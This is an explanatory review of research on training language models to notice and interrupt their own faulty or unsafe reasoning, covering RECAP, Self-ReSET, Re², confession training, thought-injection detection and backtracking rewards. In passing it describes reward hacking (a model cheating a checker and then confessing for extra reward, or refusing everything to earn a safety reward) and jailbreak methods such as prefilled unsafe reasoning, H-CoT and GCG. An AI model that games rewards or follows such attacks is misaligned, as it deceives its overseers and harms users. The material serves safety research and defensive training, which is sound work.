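| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

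Recovery from inserted reasoning kept improving as the share of harmful requests with a prefix rose to 100%, but safety on WildJailbreak peaked at a 75% share. When every harmful request comes with a prefix, the model gets no practice at starting safely on its own. The training data needs clean starts to provide that practice as well as to prevent false alarms.

Lengthening the prefix from 100 to 500 words raised safety on WildJailbreak from 73.9% to 83.7%. At 700 words, safety fell to 80.6%, and helpfulness on XSTest had dropped from 91.2% to 86.8%. On Fortress, another set of adversarial prompts, safety kept rising up to 700 words. The best length for safety is therefore uncertain, though the loss of helpfulness is clearer.

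Training on prefixes of safe reasoning lowered the share of WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered safely to 33.9%, compared with 63.4% after training without prefixes and 89.5% after training with unsafe ones. The safe prefixes already contained the difficult part of the reasoning, so the model could earn the reward just by continuing them. In reinforcement learning, cutting just before the failure begins carries the same risk if the text before the cut already determines the outcome.

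RECAP teaches the model to recover but not to do so quickly, because the reward is the same no matter when the model turns back, as long as the final answer is safe. In the reasoning that the model wrote after an inserted prefix, the first sign of reconsideration came in the first quarter in 31% of cases, in the second in 32%, in the third in 25% and in the last in 12%.

The Llama model could also recover when only the answer remained to be written. After an attacker replaced all of its reasoning with unsafe text, 98.1% of its answers were still safe, compared with 70.3% after training without prefixes. However, the requests in this test were plainly harmful, so the prompt still gave the model a strong reason to refuse.

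### Cutting at the model's own first fault

RECAP takes its prefixes from other models and keeps them fixed throughout training. Zhang and colleagues developed Self-ReSET to replace these fixed prefixes with the model's own failures. Self-ReSET also cuts the reasoning where it first becomes unsafe, rather than after a set number of words as RECAP does.

To find that point, a guard model reads the finished reasoning and marks each token as safe, controversial or unsafe based on all the text up to that token. The reasoning counts as a failure if two adjacent tokens are flagged as controversial or unsafe. The system then stores the text up to and including the earliest flagged token, so the cut again falls just after the onset. By the published definition, the earliest flagged token doesn't have to belong to the adjacent pair, so one stray flag could put the cut much too early.

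The store holds 256 prefixes, and the oldest drop out as new ones arrive. Each training step uses 64 prompts, taken from the store first and from the ordinary prompts only when the store is empty. When the model starts from a stored prefix and fails again, the system does not store the new failure, because errors could otherwise build on one another. As the model stops making one kind of mistake, examples of it leave the store and newer mistakes replace them.

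Zhang and colleagues compared this with their own implementation of RECAP because the original code was not available. They used the same rewards and prompts for both, but gave RECAP twice as many passes over the data. The table shows the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak. The first two models are versions of Qwen and Llama that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | No prefixes | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
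|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Self-ReSET's advantage over RECAP is large for both Qwen models and small for the Llama model. RECAP's prefixes did not help Qwen3-8B, possibly because a stronger model rarely makes the mistakes in a weaker model's output. Self-ReSET did not achieve its gain by refusing more. On XSTest, Qwen3-8B helped with 96.4% of the harmless requests after Self-ReSET training, compared with 96.2% after RECAP and 98.8% before training.

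Another test measured how often models recovered after different amounts of unsafe reasoning. Each model had to continue from truncated unsafe reasoning collected on WildJailbreak, and the table gives the share of safe answers.

| Model and method | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | All the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, RECAP | 38.9% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
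| DeepSeek-Llama-8B, RECAP | 72.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B, Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 60.4% | 45.3% | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 81.1% |

With Self-ReSET, Qwen3-8B's recovery was stable across depths, but the smallest model recovered only about half as often from complete unsafe reasoning as from 50 tokens of it. Zhang and colleagues' description of recovery as stable across depths therefore doesn't fit the smallest model. Training on reasoning cut at the first fault gives a model little direct practice with text long after that fault, and the stronger model seems to compensate better.

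RECAP does far worse here than in its own paper. The same base Llama model gives safe answers 40.7% of the time here, compared with 98.1% there after an attacker had replaced all its reasoning. The reproduction may be imperfect, but the tests also differ. WildJailbreak hides harmful intent behind a story or a puzzle, which makes late recovery much harder than when the prompt is obviously harmful. The flawed reasoning also came from attempts where this disguise had already worked.

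Self-ReSET recovered least often when the harm entered the reasoning gradually. Those cases came from H-CoT, a set of attacks that work a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. The two DeepSeek models never answered these attacks safely before training, so even the modest rates of safe answers afterwards were a gain. A guard would also find it hardest to locate a first unsafe token in these failures.

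The guard makes many errors even on ordinary failures. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. Of the pieces the guard flagged as unsafe, GPT-4o also labeled 94.2% unsafe. That figure is high partly because nearly nine-tenths of the sample was unsafe. The guard missed 904 unsafe pieces, about 35% of them, and the published counts imply that it also flagged about 30% of the safe ones. Requiring five adjacent flags instead of two cut the false flags from 104 to 81 but raised the misses to 990. The test measured only whether the guard classified each piece correctly as a whole, not whether it found the right token.

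### When wrong reasoning becomes hard to save

In mathematics, a wrong approach can ruin an attempt long before any line is false. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured when this happens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. It cut wrong solutions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, had the model continue from each cut, and compared its accuracy with that of a fresh start. For most wrong solutions, accuracy had already dropped significantly at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later cuts.

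Subhnil and colleagues, by contrast, found that the onset typically came about three quarters of the way through. They marked the point where recovery became nearly impossible, while Wang and colleagues looked for the first large fall in the chance of success. The models and problems also differed, but both findings could hold for the same solution if its chance of success first fell sharply early on and had nearly disappeared by the later point. An interrupt would then be useful anywhere between the two points.

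Wang and colleagues avoid onset labels altogether. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and the system cuts each one at a random point within its first 80%. The model then writes eight continuations from every prefix. The prompt allows it to give up at any time by writing "It's better to redo the question", which ends the attempt. Software then starts a new attempt without the failed text. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A restart earns an estimate of what a new attempt would be worth:

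$$r = P_{\text{correct}} \times \frac{1 - P_{\text{restart}}^{5}}{1 - P_{\text{restart}}}$$

The two probabilities are the shares of correct answers and restarts among continuations of the other seven prefixes. The fraction allows for up to five rounds, because a new attempt may also end in a restart. If 40% of those continuations are correct and 30% restart, the reward is 0.57. Restarting is then better than continuing from a prefix with a 25% chance of success, but not from one with an 80% chance.

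Random cuts also produce many prefixes from solutions that were going well. Restarting from those usually gets less reward than finishing, so the model learns both when to stop and when to continue from the same data.

The share of attempts that ended in a restart rose from 0.5% to more than 30% without prior supervised fine-tuning. Across five models and five benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO, with a similar amount of text generated in training. The largest gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 8.6% to 21.2%.

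These comparisons favour Re² because its models could keep restarting until they gave an answer, while the DAPO models had one attempt. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues gave both the same number of attempts, counted each restart as an attempt, and chose the final answer by majority vote. Re² could do worse with few attempts, since many of them ended without an answer, and was consistently ahead only with more than 64 attempts.

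Early in training, the model tended to restart when a solution had become very long, when it kept switching between approaches, or when it had resorted to trying every case. Later restarts depended more on whether the approach and its assumptions were sound. The restart rate rose sharply in the first 20 training steps and then slowly declined. A short training run could therefore produce a model that restarts often but mostly in response to length.

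Wang and colleagues conclude that models rarely recover from a bad start. Von Recum and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They interrupted the reasoning of nine open models 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through and inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph or the start of an unrelated piece of reasoning. Each model then continued from the altered reasoning eight times, and counted as robust on that problem if at least five continuations were correct. In most settings the models were robust on nearly every problem. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

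Inserted mistakes begin at a known point, but they may be too easy to correct to teach a model how to recover from a bad plan. Von Recum and colleagues chose problems that all nine models had solved, and in most of their tests they changed a single step in otherwise correct reasoning, so the earlier steps still pointed towards the answer. Wang and colleagues started from the model's own failed attempts, in which a poor approach had shaped everything that followed.

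In the nine-model study, a second model paraphrased the reasoning. This removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", and accuracy fell. Other changes prompted more of these expressions, which were associated with recovery. A developer who uses another model to tidy up training examples could therefore remove the phrases that begin an interrupt. Recovering from inserted noise and errors also lengthened the reasoning, by more than 200% in some settings.

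### What each cut teaches

A cut just before the onset of an error teaches prevention. The model practises choosing the right token where it once chose the wrong one, without reading the error. A cut just after the onset, or one sentence later, teaches repair. If the cut comes one sentence later, the model must also retract a claim that followed from the error. A cut near the end teaches late rescue, in which the model mostly has to say which earlier claims no longer stand. None of these studies compared all four cuts on the same failures. The depth tests suggest that practice at the onset carries over to later errors quite well in a strong model but only partly in a weaker one, so a weaker model probably needs some late cuts too.

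The cuts also differ in how much they depend on accurate labels. In the Varden answer, the true onset is token 120. Suppose the judge places it 20 tokens too early or too late, and the developer uses that label to decide where to cut.

| Intended cut | Label at token 100 | Label at token 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the onset | Still a correct continuation | The text contains the false date, and the target carries on without comment |
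| Just after the onset | The interrupt comes before any error | The interrupt comes 21 tokens after the error |
| One sentence later | The interrupt comes 11 tokens after the error | The interrupt comes 51 tokens after the error |
| Near the end | No change | No change |

Late labels are most harmful to prevention examples, which then teach the model to ignore an error instead of avoiding it. If a label is too early, the most affected examples are those cut just after the labeled onset, because they teach the model to interrupt before anything has gone wrong. Waiting a sentence before cutting protects against early labels, but the model then learns to react about 30 tokens later. If labels are usually within 20 tokens of the true onset, a cut 20 tokens after the label is nearly always safe, and a longer delay gains little.

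These effects are strongest in supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies whatever target it receives. They are weaker in reinforcement learning on the final result. If Self-ReSET's guard wrongly flags the reasoning for a harmless request, the model is still rewarded only for helping, so the false flag wastes a place in the store but does not teach the model to refuse. Re² avoids labeling errors because it uses no labels, but its model receives no direct signal about where the fault began.

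In reinforcement learning, the model gets no practice on failures that the guard can't detect, which probably include gradual ones like those in H-CoT. In fine-tuning, the developer may mistake an unflagged failure for a clean run, which teaches the model to continue through the errors that are hardest to notice. Where a reliable checker exists, the developer can prevent much of this by choosing clean runs based on whether the finished answer is correct, rather than on the absence of a flag.

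## In what order to train the skills

Training on the examples described so far teaches interruption directly. A developer could instead teach the model an easier skill first and build up to interruption in steps. Richard Vermillion proposed such a sequence in *From Confession to Inhibition*, posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety. The post reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test of the full sequence since. The case for the sequence rests on the work the post cites and on experiments that tested parts of the idea for other reasons.

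### The five stages

At each stage, the model has to recognise a failure a little earlier. The table applies the stages to the Varden question, where the model dates the novel to 1921 but the recorded date is 1954.

| Stage | What the model writes | Where the training data comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confession | The whole faulty answer, then a separate report: "I gave 1921 as the date of the novel. The record says 1954." | A judge checks reports on finished answers |
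| 2. Correction before the turn ends | The whole faulty answer, then "I should correct the date I gave above. It was 1954." | The stage 1 model finds failures, and the developer adds a correction at the end |
| 3. Interruption | "It came out in 1921. No, that is the year of her birth." | Models from stages 1 and 2 find failures, and the developer inserts interrupts at various points |
| 4. Hesitation | "The record has two dates, so I'll check which one is the novel's. It came out in 1954." | The developer takes stage 3 examples with very early interrupts and rewrites them as checks, questions or refusals |
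| 5. Avoidance | "It came out in 1954." | None described |

In stages 2 and 3, every accurate correction earns some reward, and earlier ones earn slightly more. Stage 5 has no training recipe of its own. Vermillion expects avoidance to emerge once the model's internal warning signs are fast and reliable enough to affect its choice of tokens.

Moving from confession to hesitation may be much harder than the table suggests. Before the error, the model, like a monitor head, can't know whether the attempt will fail. It can only estimate the risk, for example from the 40% probability it gives "1921". Confessing requires the model to recognize an error that has already happened, and it could become good at that without learning to estimate risk.

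### The argument for starting with confession

To avoid writing the false date, the model needs an internal signal that "1921" is wrong. The signal has to reach the computation that chooses the next token and outweigh whatever made "1921" likely. To report the error afterwards, the model needs the signal and a way to express it, but the signal doesn't have to outweigh anything. Vermillion concludes that recognition should be easier to train than prevention. Training recognition may also strengthen signals that the model can later use while it is still writing.

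Training a model to confess after an answer could plausibly change its behaviour during the answer. As the model writes a confession, its attention mechanism reads the hidden states from the answer. Training on the confession therefore also adjusts the weights that produced those states, even if a loss mask excludes every token of the answer. But the model might instead learn to compare the finished text with the record only when a prompt asks for a report, which would leave its behaviour during the answer unchanged.

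Vermillion proposes training the stages one after another and testing between them whether the expected signals have developed. A model trained on all the stages at once might find signals that work reasonably well for the mixture of tasks without learning what each stage was meant to teach. Vermillion proposes joint training as a comparison, so its preference for a strict sequence is a hypothesis too.

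The confession task stays active in the later stages as a check on the interrupts. If the model interrupts a correct answer, an honest confession should report no fault, which would expose the false alarm. If confessions become less accurate as interrupts become more common, the later training may be damaging the signals it depends on. The check is limited because the same weights produce both the interrupt and the confession. A model that misreads 1954 in the record as Varden's year of birth may interrupt a correct answer and then confess to an error it never made. The judge can catch this only if it has independent access to the facts.

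### What confession training shows

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced confession training in 2025. After its main answer, the model writes an account of its own behaviour that is rewarded only for honesty. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can report its own misbehaviour and keep what it gained from it. They argue that a reward for honesty alone is harder to game than an ordinary task reward.

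*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the result as a low false-negative rate, meaning that the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. This alone does not show good recognition, because a model that confessed after every answer would miss nothing. The rate of false confessions matters just as much for a model that will later interrupt itself.

Vermillion cites this work as evidence that models confess to misbehaviour far more reliably than they avoid it, and infers that recognition is easier than prevention. The reward design could also explain the gap. Suppose a model can fool the checker on a programming task it can't solve honestly. Cheating earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0, and an honest report adds 1 in either case. Cheating and then confessing therefore earns 2, while an honest attempt with an honest report earns 1. Training on these rewards would favour cheating even in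 a model that could easily avoid it. The gap would then result from the rewards and be weak evidence of which skill is harder.

The same example shows why honesty in a confession may not carry over to an interrupt. Confessing doesn't lower the model's task reward, because the answer is already finished. If the model interrupts its own cheating and makes an honest attempt instead, it loses the point that the checker would have given the cheating answer. This would be a serious problem for failures that the task reward encourages, but not for the Varden question, where a checker that has the record rewards the correct date.

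Some evidence suggests that training a model to admit one kind of fault can help it admit others. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, although the admissions still came after the behaviour.

*Split Personality Training* also points out that confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary answers, which could make those answers worse. Its method puts the honest reporter in a LoRA adapter that is off while the model answers, so the training can't affect the answer. The curriculum could not use this safeguard, at least in that form, because it needs confession training to change what the model does while answering.

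### Detecting a change to the hidden states

A confession can draw on the finished text, so it doesn't show whether the model has access to its own internal state. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this access by adding a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to the hidden states of Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, which leaves no trace in the prompt. They told the model that a thought might be injected and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injection in about 39% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that did not.

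Reports of an injection have been traced to two groups of features inside the model. One group, numbering in the hundreds of thousands, responds weakly to changes in different directions. The other makes the model answer "no" by default. The model can report an injection when enough weak evidence suppresses that default.

With this default, the model reports much less than it could. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A trained vector, added to the model throughout, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training set, with no false alarms. These results support Vermillion's claim that current training leaves models with some unused ability to monitor themselves.

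Vermillion also cites the finding that preference training produces the ability to detect injections and supervised fine-tuning does not. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B published versions from each stage of training. The version after supervised fine-tuning reported injections more often when there were none than when there were. After preference training with DPO, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 10 points. However, both stages used general chat data. The vector that raised detection by 75 points was trained on supervised examples of correct reports, so supervised training can work when the examples are about detection itself.

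Some apparent detection may be only a tendency to say "yes". In a test described in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), researchers asked a model about an injected thought and about unrelated matters, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections pushed the answers to both kinds of question towards "yes", and this shift explained the whole effect. A zero false-alarm rate can't rule this out, because without an injection nothing pushes the model towards "yes".

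Macar and colleagues have better evidence against this explanation in the model they studied. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, they injected the difference between the two concepts' directions, and then the opposite of that difference. Both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs, but at most one could have done so if detection depended on a single "yes" direction.

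The injection experiment differs from self-interruption in two ways. First, the prompt told the model that an injection was possible and asked about it directly. When the prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms rose, and a model must interrupt itself without being asked anything. Second, the injected direction was foreign to the model's normal computation, whereas a false date comes from ordinary processing, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

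### Detection without resistance

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven models for this kind of detection on 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 others. After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%. It named the concept in 71.2% of cases and raised no false alarms on clean inputs. Llama-3-8B reached only 43.3%.

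The models learned quite a narrow skill. The detector trained into Gemma-2-9B worked well on directions close to those in its training data, even when a different method had produced them, but it caught at most 9% of injections in very different directions. If confession training is equally narrow, a model that learns to recognise false dates may not recognise a flawed plan.

The trained models did not use detection to protect their answers. In a test on 150 factual questions, the researchers steered five models towards a chosen wrong answer, and all five gave that answer more often after detection training. The increase ranged from 4.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B to 25.4 in Gemma-2-9B, where the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase occurred because the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as the chosen wrong answer, while the trained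 models stayed fluent.

That explanation can't account for the side effects that appeared without steering. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 1 of 100 harmful requests before detection training and 23 afterwards. Gemma's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the adapter's strength by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% with no loss of detection.

Vermillion cites the high detection rate but not these results. The results show that recognition training can damage a model before any later stage can help. They don't refute the curriculum, since its later stages train the model to act on what it recognises, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa themselves suggest adding a training objective for resistance. But a developer who follows the curriculum should measure safety and accuracy after the confession stage, as well as the quality of the confessions.

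*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports almost the opposite weakness. Four open models mostly failed to notice errors in their own reasoning, but they tended to turn away from the wrong path when researchers inserted a statement of low confidence into the text. Even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

The two findings are compatible. The inserted warning was part of the prefix, so it affected every later token. In the steering experiments, the model reported an injection when asked, but that report was never in the context for its factual answers. A model may have to write down what it has recognised before it can use that information. If so, training written interrupts would be more promising than improving internal signals and hoping they change the answer on their own.

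### Whether judging improves doing

Outside the steering experiments, there is better evidence that training a model to assess finished work changes how it does the work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. They rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems in one version, and only for judging whether its own solutions were correct in another. They also combined the two tasks in different ways, always with 1,000 training steps. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

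| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging for 400 steps, then solving for 600 | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Training a model only to judge solutions made it about as accurate at solving problems as training it to solve them. Training on solving helped judging much less. It barely improved the smallest model's judgments of another model's solutions (from 45.6% to 45.9%), while training on judging raised that score to 62.3%. The starting score was worse than a coin toss, so judging isn't always an easy skill that the model already has.

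Chen and colleagues also tested recovery from errors in unfinished reasoning. They collected solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as partial reasoning with mistakes, and had the models continue that reasoning. The model trained on judging reached the right answer much more often than the original model, while the one trained on solving did only slightly better than the original. This is the closest existing evidence for the step from confession to interruption. But the test counted correct final answers, which a model can reach by silently bypassing a mistake, and did not measure correction latency.

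The gain may also have little to do with recognising faults. The model saw the problem and a proposed solution, but not the reasoning trace behind it. To judge the solution well, it probably had to redo much of the problem, so the task also gave it practice at solving.

The results partly support Vermillion on order. Keeping the tasks in separate steps worked better than combining them in every step. But judging first and then solving was no better on average than judging alone, and alternating did better than the fixed sequence in all three models. This favours returning to the confession task repeatedly, as the curriculum does, over completing it once and moving on. Chen and colleagues did not test solving first and judging second, so the experiment can't show that judging has to come first.

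*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar transfer in agents that write software. Qwen3.5-4B attempted a task, wrote an explanation of what had happened, and trained on the explanation alone, with the attempt masked out of the loss. After 20 updates, the model solved 49.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44.2% before training and 48.0% after 40 updates of GRPO. It wrote no explanations during the test, so the improvement must have come from its changed weights.

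The training favored correct steps over incorrect ones. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the steps in earlier attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones had become more probable, compared with 44% and 45% under GRPO. Light and colleagues suggest the mechanism described earlier, in which training on later text adjusts the hidden states of the attempt through attention. A single update changed the model's predictions most in the first tenth of an attempt, which is at least consistent with an effect on early decisions.

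The prompt for these explanations asked for a mistaken or important decision, the evidence about it, a correction where needed, and the circumstances in which the lesson would apply again. The model may therefore have learned better strategies without becoming better at noticing failures, and the main experiments did not measure whether it interrupted itself. A developer could still use the format. Giving double weight to the passages that stated corrections raised success on a set of training problems to 54.4%, compared with 50.6% when all passages had equal weight.

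Performance during training stopped improving after about 20 updates, perhaps because the explanations had become repetitive. Confession training that continues through all the later stages could also stop improving unless it keeps introducing new kinds of failure.

### Recovery without a confession stage

The main objection to the curriculum is that models can learn to recover during generation without it. The [RESET] models, SafeRI and Self-ReSET were trained without a confession stage, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to write "wait" without any examples to learn from.

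Some models need no extra training. McKenzie and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Under steering, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Their test with off-topic openings also suggests that the model can notice a failure just by reading its own words. If so, it may not need the internal signals that confession is meant to build. A false date is harder to notice this way, because the sentence looks normal until the model compares it with the record.

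Another method reverses the order. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains the model to prefer correct reasoning steps, then to flag a wrong step and replace it, on the reasoning that a model must be able to produce good steps before it can write good repairs. Vermillion focuses on recognising errors and says much less about where the ability to repair them comes from. This matters because McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuning produced more restarts without making them more successful. A model could complete the confession stage and recognise its errors sooner, but still be unable to write anything better.

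In Vermillion's defence, none of these systems was compared with a version that had learned to confess first. Their success shows that confession isn't necessary for interruption, but learning it first might still help a model recognise failures earlier, or recognise more kinds of them. Models trained with Self-ReSET still recovered poorly when harm entered the reasoning gradually. Judging the whole answer could teach a model to recognise such failures, but not necessarily to catch them early, because the first steps may look harmless until the model has written the later ones.

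To test whether learning to confess first helps a model learn to interrupt itself, a developer could give two copies of a model the same interruption training and train only one of them to confess beforehand. Vermillion proposes an experiment with questions about an invented database, but it does not include this comparison. Every model in the experiment that learns to interrupt has already learned to confess and to correct itself at the end of the turn, so a good result could come entirely from the interruption training.

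## How much reward an interrupt should earn

In reinforcement learning, a model learns to interrupt itself only if interrupting earns more than carrying on. *From Confession to Inhibition* proposes rewarding every accurate correction, with slightly more for earlier ones. It leaves open what the model should earn for a correct answer that needed no correction, or for interrupting an answer that would have been correct. Those rewards determine how sure the model should be that it is making an error before it stops.

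### Five outcomes

An attempt can end in five ways, shown here for the Varden question.

| Outcome | What the model writes | Reward if only the final answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1954 | 1 |
| Repaired failure | 1921, an interrupt, then 1954 | 1 |
| Failed repair | 1921, an interrupt, then 1945 | 0 |
| False alarm | 1954, an interrupt, then 1954 again | 1 |
| Missed failure | 1921, and carries on | 0 |

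Rewarding only the final answer is the simplest choice. Self-ReSET does this, giving every safe answer the same reward however the model reached it. Nobody has to judge whether an interrupt was justified, and the model can't earn anything just by writing "wait" more often. But clean runs, repaired failures and harmless false alarms all earn the same reward, so comparing them gives GRPO no training signal.

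This gives the model little reason to avoid false alarms. Suppose an interrupt rescues half of the answers that have gone wrong and spoils 5% of those that haven't. If $p$ is the chance that the current answer has gone wrong, interrupting gains $0.5p$ on average and loses $0.05(1-p)$. The gain is larger once $p$ passes about 9%, so interrupting is worthwhile even when the answer is nine times as likely to be right as wrong.

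A developer can instead set a separate reward for each outcome. Han and colleagues seem to do this in PASR, which subtracts 0.5 for an unnecessary refinement. But their published formula has no term for whether the model refined anything, so an attempt with average accuracy and no refinement would also lose 0.5. Unless the code differs from the formula, PASR bases the reward only on the final result, with a bonus or penalty depending on how it compares with the average.

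*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate reward for each of the model's choices. A probe flags a claim that may be false, and the model then maintains, retracts or corrects it. A correction can earn up to 0.95 and a retraction at most 0.65, because a reader gains more from the right fact than from a withdrawn claim. Maintaining the claim earns 0, and an illegible reply earns −0.2. The model therefore loses nothing by retracting a true claim. That is tolerable when a separate probe decides which claims to question, but a model that triggers its own interrupts needs a reward that penalizes false alarms.

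### Reinforcement learning with a price on false alarms

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF), by Sel and colleagues, sets a reward value for interrupts. In its format, the model interrupts by writing two special tokens. The first names the type of violation, such as toxicity or bad health advice, and the second gives the number of tokens to delete. The model then continues from the point before the deleted passage.

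The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 examples. The model to be trained writes safe answers to ordinary requests, and a prompted model inserts a harmful passage partway through each one. The prompt asks for a passage that fits the surrounding text, turns harmful within about a sentence and is as subtle as possible. It lists 18 categories of violation and excludes questions about coding and mathematics. In one example, an answer in favour of a new vaccine continues with the harmless words "There also are" and then raises unfounded doubts about the vaccine's safety. The deletion covers the harmful passage and any lead-in to it. Because the original answer was safe, the developer knows exactly where the model should resume and what it should write.

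The published recipe for these examples appears to contain a mistake. Let $x$ be the prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$ the two parts of the safe answer, and $v$ the violation inserted between them. In the paper, the input is $x$ followed by $a_1$, and the target is the two special tokens followed by $a_2$. Neither includes $v$. Training on these examples as written would teach the model to delete good text, with nothing in the input to indicate how many tokens to delete. The trained models work too well for that to be likely, so the input was probably $x$, $a_1$ and $v$, with a loss mask over $v$. Anyone who reproduces the method should include the violation.

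The second stage uses GRPO with a critic, a language model that reads the whole output. The critic's instructions are to mark each violation and suggest the smallest edit that fixes it, or to answer "No" if there are none. The standard is strict enough that one example in the prompt replaces "man" with "person" in a sentence about good leaders. The rewards are as follows.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
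| Clean run | +1 |
| Repaired failure | +1 |
| Failed repair | −0.2 |
| False alarm | −0.5 |
| Missed failure | −1 |

A repair succeeds only if the critic finds the resulting answer safe, coherent and useful. If the model deletes too few tokens, some of the harm remains and the repair fails, so the reward also depends on whether the model counted correctly. Deleting too many doesn't lower the reward as long as the rewritten answer is good. A clean run only has to be safe, so a model might try to earn +1 by refusing everything. To guard against this, the critic is instructed to mark refusals of normal questions too.

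A false alarm reduces the reward by 0.5 even if the final answer is excellent. It therefore earns less than a failed repair, which leaves the user with a worse answer. This order matters less than it seems, because a model deciding whether to interrupt never chooses between the two. If the answer contains a violation, the model risks a failed repair by interrupting and a missed failure by continuing. Without a violation, it chooses between a false alarm and a clean run.

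The training also keeps the supervised loss from the first stage, weighted at 0.1, so that the model doesn't forget the format. The paper mentions a further penalty for reproducing one of the inserted violations but doesn't give its size.

### What the backtracking reward achieved

Sel and colleagues trained five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and on an attack that inserts harmful material after a harmless beginning. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the five models, where lower is better.

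| Training | Harmful requests | Harm inserted partway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Supervised training with backtracking | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Both stages of RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Reinforcement learning gave no further protection against the inserted harmful text, probably because that attack closely resembles the supervised examples. It helped a lot on ordinary harmful requests, where the model writes the harmful text itself. This fits the earlier finding that models recover better from their own failures after practising on them.

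The version of RLBF without backtracking is a surprisingly weak comparison. It used RLBF's rewards for safe and unsafe answers, yet improved by only 2 to 4 points on harmful requests. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a much larger gain in the Self-ReSET experiments, although on a different test. A stronger version of ordinary training might have narrowed RLBF's lead.

GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt, also succeeded less often after RLBF (4.3–4.7% of the time) than after supervised training alone (5.7–6.6%). An adapted version that also tried to suppress the backtracking tokens did no better. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original models'. But Sel and colleagues do not report how often the trained models deleted text from harmless answers, which the −0.5 is meant to limit.

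In another test, blocking the special tokens in a trained model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1% to 18%. Blocking them only in the middle of the answer raised it to 7%. The rate with ordinary instruction training was 24%, so RLBF had lowered it by 23 points, but only 6 of those points remained when the model couldn't delete anything. The test may exaggerate the model's dependence on the tokens, since it had trained with them available. Still, the model seems to have learned mainly to correct harmful text and much less to avoid writing it. The reward helps explain this, because a clean run and a repaired failure both earn +1, so the only incentive to avoid a violation is the risk that the repair will fail.

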